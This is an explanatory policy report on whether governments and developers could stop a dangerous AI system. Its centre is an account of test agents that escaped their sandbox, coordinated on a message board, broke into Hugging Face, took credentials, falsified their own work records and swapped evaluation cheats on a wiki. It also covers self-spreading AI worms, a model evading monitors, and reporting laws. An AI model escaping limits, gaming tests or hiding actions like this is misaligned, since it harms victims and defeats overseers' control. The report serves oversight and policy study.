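# Would governments stop a dangerous AI system that threatens critical infrastructure or spreads across computers?

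## The question and the three possible responses

Artificial intelligence systems can now break into computer networks without a person guiding each step. If such a system attacked essential services or began copying itself between computers, would governments, AI companies or the firms that run power, water and payment systems stop it in time?

The Axios article *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that a company can turn off individual servers, but that strong AI systems run across many machines and "there's no single plug to pull". It contrasts this with President Trump's remark that we "always have something to stop them", a version of the common answer that the government would just switch a dangerous system off.

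"Governments would switch it off" also combines several claims. Someone has to know that an AI system is causing the trouble and where it is running. Someone needs the legal right to act. There has to be a working way to shut the system down, and the people in charge have to be willing to accept the loss of whatever else shuts down with it. Turning off a model on a company's own servers is also very different from turning off one that has been copied onto ten thousand strangers' computers.

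A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, in as many copies as the hardware allows. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers use the models over the internet. These are called *hosted* models. Other developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish weights for anyone to download, and their models are called *open-weight*. An *AI agent* is a model set up to take actions with software tools over many steps. For example, it might search a network, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

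A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. *Critical infrastructure* means the systems whose failure would endanger life, security or the economy. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) lists energy, water, telecommunications, transportation and finance. Its worst case for electricity is a power cut after which nobody can restore the lights, heat and telephones.

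### What the strongest models can do in hacking

The best recent measurement is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. Its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and, unlike earlier versions, no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

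The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so a member of the public could not simply repeat them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A utility with staff monitoring its network would be a harder target, but this test did not measure how much harder.

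In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first model to which it gave that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody directing each step. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on challenges that use real software and hardware, and it solved only 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier. On infrastructure specifically, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries.

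Attacks so far have been more ordinary than this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says none of the weaknesses involved are new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). One likely reason is that many attackers use cheap open-weight models, which trail the best hosted ones. In July the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, which the institute did not promise, downloadable models could have abilities like those in the Zero Energy test by the middle of 2027. The NCSC forecasts in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

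### Three responses, and who can carry them out

*Proactive containment* covers the steps a government or company takes before harm occurs, such as testing a model before release, releasing it only to selected users, or isolating it during tests. OpenAI did this when it delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections.

*Partial restriction* leaves a system running but limits who can use it, what they can use it for, which capabilities are available or how much computing power it can use. OpenAI, for instance, refuses more kinds of hacking-related requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Governments can impose restrictions too, as the United States did with its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

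*Full shutdown* means stopping every running copy of a system that the responder can reach. For example, a developer could stop all the servers that run a model, for every customer at once. Copies could still be running on computers the developer doesn't control.

Only the developer of a hosted model can carry out all three responses on its own authority, and it can do so quickly. OpenAI already has a routine for small stops. According to Axios, an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

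Cloud providers, which rent out computers, can vet customers, cap their usage or suspend their machines, though they often know little about what a customer is running. The operator of a power grid or a hospital can keep AI agents away from its control equipment, reduce their permissions, or disconnect its own network. Disconnecting protects the service but leaves the AI system running elsewhere.

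Regulators and courts mostly act by ordering others to act. If a statute allows it, a regulator can demand tests or order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A court can enforce such an order, and in some countries it can let the police delete malicious software from infected computers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can attack servers abroad, where domestic orders have no force, but this risks a dispute with the host country.

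### Where the off switch is

Suppose criminals use a hosted model to break into hospitals. The model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can close the criminals' accounts or train the model to refuse their requests. Refusals have improved. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The main difficulty is telling the criminals from other customers. Martin reports that the NCSC found attackers buying access through illegal resellers. Someone who buys that way can replace a closed account. Turning the model off for everybody would work, but legitimate users would lose it too.

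The same servers may also run agents that attack without being told to. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Small versions of this have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and over the same summer models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The AI Security Institute also had to disclose that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained action against real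 people and organisations.

In these cases, whoever is running the test can end it without affecting any paying customers. But that person has to know there is something to stop, and good behaviour in earlier tests doesn't reliably predict good behaviour in later ones. OpenAI built decoy targets into a hacking exercise and found that GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking apparently reversed because the scenarios differed.

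The developer cannot stop a system that runs on stolen or open weights, because nobody can recall a file that others have already copied. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over and used them to devise a separate attack for each new target. It never contacted a hosted model, so hosted models' refusals and usage limits did not affect it. In a week it took over about 62% of a 33-machine network (Page, 2026, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*).

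Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes a separate experiment by the safety group Palisade, in which a small Alibaba model, starting from a single prompt, spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Across all its trials, the model managed to copy itself about a third of the time. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, objected that such test environments are often "like soft jelly", and he expects the model would find it much harder to spread through a company with even moderate monitoring. That is a fair objection to the success rates, but stopping a model that had spread would still mean shutting it down on every infected machine, and the owners may not know their machines are infected. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread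 across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, reports Anthropic's warning that small models could be able to spread across vulnerable smart devices within months, and few people check what their smart devices are running.

The remaining possibility is a hybrid, a small program that spreads like an ordinary worm and sends its questions to a hosted model. No public case seems to fit exactly. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes the nearest one, in which attackers built an agent that takes over AI models left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Nobody has shown that this agent copies itself. If a true hybrid appeared, the model's developer could cut off its access, and every copy would lose its guidance at once. But the copies would remain on the infected machines, and their author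 could point them at another model, so someone would also have to clean the machines one at a time. Guan and colleagues explain that the laboratory worm could get around such a cutoff because devices too weak to run a model sent their queries to one on another hijacked machine.

### Four conditions, and how they multiply

Whatever form the system takes, an intervention succeeds only if four things are true together:

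1. Someone notices the threat and traces it to its source.
2. Someone has the legal power to act.
3. The means of stopping it work.
4. Those in charge accept the cost.

Drawing on experience with infrastructure, Cilluffo and Sellers similarly argue that warnings achieve little unless somebody has the authority, resources and responsibility to act on them. Somani and colleagues found that in 2025 governments and developers had no common framework for recognising a loss of control, that the industry's safety plans set no clear threshold for declaring an emergency, and that ordinary security tools might not be enough to contain such an emergency.

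An intervention can be likely to fail even if each of the four conditions it requires is likely to hold. Suppose each has an 80% chance of holding (this is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these chances). If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 90% each it is about 66%, and at 70% it is about 24%.

The conditions are not independent, however. Strictly, each figure after the first should be the chance that a condition holds *given* that the earlier ones do:

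P(success) = P(noticed) × P(legal power | noticed) × P(means work | noticed, legal power) × P(cost accepted | all three)

With four conditions at 80% each, this can put the chance that all four hold anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if the conditions always hold or fail together. It is 20% if no two ever fail in the same case, because the four 20% failure rates then add up to 80%.

The conditions for stopping a dangerous AI system may be positively or negatively correlated. An attack that blacks out a city is hard to miss, lets governments use emergency powers, and makes voters willing to accept a drastic response, so the conditions tend to be met together. Timing has the opposite effect. Early on, the system is in few places and easy to stop, but nothing terrible has happened yet and a shutdown looks like an overreaction. By the time everyone agrees to act, the system may have spread too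 far to stop.

Suppose governments discover half of all threats early, when the means of stopping them work 90% of the time but leaders accept the consequences of using them only 30% of the time. They discover the other half late, when the means work only 30% of the time but leaders accept the consequences 90% of the time. The chance of stopping a threat is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, in both cases. Each condition averages 60% across all threats, so multiplying the averages would give 36%, which is too high. Doubts about detection or legal power would lower the 27% further.

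However, the multiplication covers only one attempt by one responder. A developer can shut down its own servers without a new law, and a water company can disconnect its pumps before ministers reach a decision. If two independent attempts each have a 41% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Additional attempts help most with a hosted model, because the developer, its cloud provider and a regulator can each act on the same few data centres. They help much less with copies on private computers in dozens of countries, because stopping one copy leaves the others running.

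## Noticing the danger and tracing its source

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how long it can take to notice a dangerous AI system and trace its source, even in favourable conditions. The agents ran on OpenAI's own servers, OpenAI's security tools monitored the network, and the company had strong reasons to stop them. OpenAI still took 22 days from the first monitoring alert to halt the test, and a week from the end of the attack to work out that its own agents were responsible.

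OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off the safeguards it puts on its products to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, there were 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving each other messages on a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*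 (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

### The timeline

The dates below come from OpenAI's account, except for Hugging Face's own disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
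| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that they don't need to stop the run. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken administrator control of a shared software service. OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. |
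| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and blocks ExploitGym from running at all. |
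| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the prototype's model family and locks away its weights. It finds and stops one last version on July 29. |

### Why it took 22 days to stop the test

The June 27 alert was correct and came two weeks before the break-in. The people who investigated it found the improvised message board and knew much of what was happening, but they decided the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't say why. One plausible explanation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so an alert can look like a sign that the test is working.

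Some people at OpenAI had known about part of the problem even longer, since the late-May sighting about 54 days before the halt. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They treated the incident as a software flaw. They fixed it, told the software's maker and restarted the tests. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, the agents were back on the internet by another route.

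The volume of activity probably made this worse. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) quotes people familiar with OpenAI's methods, who say it often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. But Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't know why leading developers fail to analyse their agents' logs, which to him "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

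On July 19 OpenAI treated the alert as serious, but responders still took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the test. During that time agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a group of servers. One agent finished its assigned exercise three minutes before the halt began. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and stop evaluations by type of task or agent, which suggests that its responders had no adequate tool for this in July.

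Five and a half hours is also long compared with the attack. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on July 11, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. If OpenAI had received an alert at that first command and responded as quickly as it did on July 19, it would have begun stopping the agents at about 21:40, a couple of hours before they first got administrator-level access. By then they had taken some of Hugging Face's passwords and keys. Responding that quickly would have limited the damage, but an alert in June or early July could have prevented it.

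### Why it took a week to find the source

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly, partly because it uses AI to sort through its security alerts. It then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could see what the agents had done but didn't know which model powered them, though it thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. The hosted models it first asked to analyse the logs refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers.

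On July 16, Hugging Face publicly described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. By then, OpenAI had spent weeks dealing with agents that kept escaping their restrictions. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask about its own data. Delangue later said he had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

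The two companies made the connection on July 20, after a few hours of comparing what they had found. While investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

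This makes the seven-day delay look avoidable, since an agency with access to both companies' records could probably have matched them sooner. But the attribution also depended on OpenAI investigating its own systems and admitting what it found, and a criminal group would do neither. If the agents had been running on stolen weights or a downloaded model, Hugging Face might have had no other company's records to compare with its own. A week is therefore an optimistic estimate for tracing an attack by someone who wants to stay hidden.

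### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems, where it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its credentials. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies' teams connected. However, METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and its investigators don't know why so many ended then. Whatever ended those runs may also have helped stop the attack.

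OpenAI did not stop the agents until July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network. Shutting down the whole model family took another ten days, until July 29, because OpenAI overlooked a little-used version, even though it had full control of its servers.

Nothing made public so far indicates that a government agency noticed the attack first, traced it or helped to end it. Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, according to Reuters' sources. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI, which declined to comment, had opened an investigation. On July 23, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* that the White House was monitoring the incident, which OpenAI had already explained publicly. On July 31, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a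 House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the agents in real time. Government officials met leading AI companies in early August.

### Would the safeguards on OpenAI's products have caught it?

OpenAI argues in its technical report that its safeguards would have worked, and it gives three reasons. Its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, giving the agents the standard instructions and software setup of its coding product cut their tendency to attack systems outside the exercise to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI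 tested.

The filter result is the weakest of these. ExploitGym consists of hacking exercises, so a filter against hacking would presumably also flag an agent that was doing its exercise properly. If the filter raised flags throughout the test, staff couldn't have learned from them that some agents had moved on to a real company.

The hundredfold reduction is more impressive. As a crude illustration, applying it to the 700 agents that joined the attack would leave seven. They would have had far fewer partners to share discoveries with and might never have got into Hugging Face. But one successful agent would be enough, and developers run tests with tens of thousands of agents.

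More basically, these safeguards cover customers' use of a finished product, while the break-in happened inside the lab during a test of an unreleased model. Developers deliberately turn off some safeguards in such tests because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect this gap to matter more over time because developers will often use their most capable models internally before anyone else does, possibly with fewer restrictions.

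OpenAI says it now uses automated monitors to read the reasoning models write as they work, and is extending the monitors to training and evaluation. It says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day would have been enough to stop the test, even at the pace of July 19.

I doubt the monitors alone would have done it, because people had already received a correct alert in June and let the test run.

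The more important change may be OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. Under that rule, the June 27 responders would have had to stop the run, because they had confirmed the alarm was real.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the monitors. OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour while studying the incident, so good results on that incident are less surprising than they would be on a new one. The method also relies on models writing down what they are doing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's evaluations found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

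Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked these claims. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and saw about 1,300 records of agents' work. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for their analysis. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident, what it planned to change, or whether the claims in its own report were accurate. METR's findings are therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but the explanation of why staff let the test continue comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

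Critics of this arrangement include David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, who told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the developer's goodwill for future access. METR's researchers acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. They say this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

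### The duty to tell a government

One remedy for developers missing or misjudging the signs is to make them report incidents to someone else. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

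New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also define a critical safety incident this way. Under the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025, developers have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That version takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to apply to the events of July.

Arnold and Llerena explain why the definition is so hard to meet. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

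They concluded in July that the break-in arguably did not qualify, partly because they doubted whether the agents had deceived anyone. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report has since weakened that doubt by showing that agents did extensive research into falsifying the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some successful, small-scale falsification. OpenAI says the attempts it observed never affected the logs its monitors see. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is still a serious obstacle, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

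California reached its view before METR published. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. OpenAI opposed the earlier bill and now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

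Nolan reports that no US federal law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The White House has a voluntary framework for testing models before release, but what it has published about the framework includes no public system for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two days.

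### Would a reporting duty have shortened the delays?

That depends mostly on which event would have started the clock. Here are the dates by which OpenAI would have had to report under a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline, supposing that the law had covered each event:

| Event that starts the clock | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting in late May (about May 26) | May 29 | June 10 |
| Alert on June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
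| Discovery on July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| Link to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

OpenAI went public on July 21, one day after it made the link, so a reporting duty that began on July 20 would have changed nothing. With a 15-day deadline, a report about the June 27 alert would have been due in the middle of the attack, and one about July 5 would have been due on July 20, the day OpenAI made the link. Getting a report before July 11 would have required either a 72-hour deadline or a rule that covered the May sighting. The law would also have had to cover near misses, because none of these early events had caused the kind of harm that the state laws list.

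An early report alone wouldn't have stopped the test. An official who read in June that some agents had been leaving each other notes would have had to see a danger that OpenAI's on-call staff did not. The report would more likely have helped inside the company. Somebody would have had to write it and senior people would have had to approve it, so the leaders who handled the July 5 incident would probably have known about the message board.

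Reports could also speed up attribution if one agency received them from both the companies hosting the attackers and the victims. In July, Hugging Face went to law enforcement, while a report from OpenAI under the California Legislature's *SB 53* would have gone to the state's emergency office. The law lets that office pass reports on to the federal government, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will compare them with complaints the FBI receives. Other companies wouldn't have learned much either, because the law exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

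Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover loss of control and serious security failures even when nobody gets hurt. But they would accept slower deadlines for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can concentrate on fixing the problem. Slower deadlines make sense if the reports are meant to help governments learn from incidents, but a slow report is of little use to someone trying to stop an attack in progress. For that purpose, their suggestion of a brief initial notice followed by a fuller account would work better.

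### Other incidents in 2026

The July break-in was one of several. Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own agents within days, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these incidents triggered California's law. The public knows about them because the companies disclosed them voluntarily.

By contrast, OpenAI confirmed another incident only after Reuters reported it in September. For roughly two months, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in their evaluations. According to Nolan, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers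 had pressured anyone. It said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. It promised to publish its own voluntary framework.

The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so there is no way to tell whether the report met the deadline. The EU's rules may have led OpenAI to file a report that American law did not require, but the report did not inform the public.

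Tracing these agents should have been easy, because about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The wiki's volunteer moderators noticed the strange pages and began deleting them in June. The agents carried on, and one of them posted a backup location for the others. The edits stopped abruptly only after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI viewed the site, which the researchers take as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down.

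## Proactive containment before a model is released

OpenAI took 22 days to stop a test on its own servers, so governments have good reason to look for danger before a model reaches customers. This takes four steps: officials get access to the model, they test how well it can hack, someone decides whether the results are alarming, and the developer releases the model normally, releases it with conditions, or holds it back. In 2026 the United States tried this with several models, though no federal law required developers to take part.

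### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows how the testing and judging work. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

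OpenAI then compared these results with its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. The framework rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. GPT-5.6 Sol got the lower rating of "High". According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't put together a complete attack on its own.

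This took a while even for the model's developer. OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and announced 26 days later that Astra met the criteria for one. Government testers seeing a model for the first time have to do similar work with less knowledge of it.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

The first limited release of 2026 was Anthropic's own decision. On April 7 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary, given that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations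 also got access.

By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The public still couldn't use the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a general release would need very strong safeguards against misuse, and neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet.

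That was on June 2. Within ten days, Anthropic released Fable 5, which the law firm HSF Kramer describes as essentially Mythos with safety guardrails, and the Commerce Department used export controls to force it off the market, citing reports that people could get around the guardrails. The public had waited about two months for a version of Mythos and lost it within days. Anthropic has kept the Mythos models restricted for longer. When it introduced a later version, Mythos 5.1, it still limited access to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

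### The June executive order

The government already had some access to new models. Under earlier agreements, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, could test major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. In May, the department signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

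President Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes this to reported concerns from David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar". Trump signed a scaled-back version on June 2.

Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Developers could ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

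Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before everyone else does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could go undetected if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Fable 5 is an early example of the last problem. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model shortly after the order and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Days after the release, the Commerce Department still decided that the model was too dangerous to leave available. Officials had had at most ten days under the new order,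 so a full 30-day review might have worked better. But many more people try to get around a model's safeguards after release than before it, and some will probably find ways that the testers missed.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but in late June two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

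The officials relied on a request because the June order had given them no power to insist, and its framework didn't exist yet. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. According to the law firm Steptoe, the list wasn't public and there was no way to apply. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day, ending the restriction after 13 days.

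OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from network defenders and others, and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. But a 13-day delay is a modest drawback if officials use the time to find problems. Nobody has said publicly what officials tested during the delay or whether the results changed anything.

### The framework nobody can read

The White House said it finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, then told companies at an August 4 meeting that it wouldn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

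In September the government released 132 pages of records after the group Protect Democracy sued for them. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still an open question which models the framework covers.

Governments have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn something from them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear, especially when it depends on companies volunteering. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies left out of the briefings won't join because they don't know enough about the procedure.

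### The release of Astra

Astra was the strongest model to come up for release after the framework was finished. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

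OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after that announcement. The company at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It also added automated monitors that can stop an agent's unauthorised actions. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded such monitors when testers told it to.

OpenAI took these steps under its own policy, and it mentioned no government request or approval in its announcements on September 1 and 3. Officials had approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one, even though OpenAI rated that model less dangerous than Astra. Astra went straight to the public, with limits that OpenAI described as its own. The government may well have reviewed Astra under the secret framework and been satisfied, but outsiders can't tell.

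### Is this a licensing system?

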